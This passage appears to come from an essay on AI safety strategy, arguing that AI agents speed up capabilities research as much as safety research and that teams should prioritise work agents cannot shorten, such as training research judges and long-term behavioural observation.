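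The same agents also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If they halve both the lead time and the wait for the dangerous ability, a team that starts today is as likely to be late as before. Companies gain time only if they use agents to speed up safety work more than capabilities work. Superalignment's plan had the same weakness, since an automated alignment researcher could probably have done other AI research too.

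A team that expects better agents next year can reasonably postpone routine experiments that those agents will do quickly. It should begin with the work that agents can't shorten, such as training people to judge research, agreeing on what a successful test would show, and watching how systems behave over months of real use.
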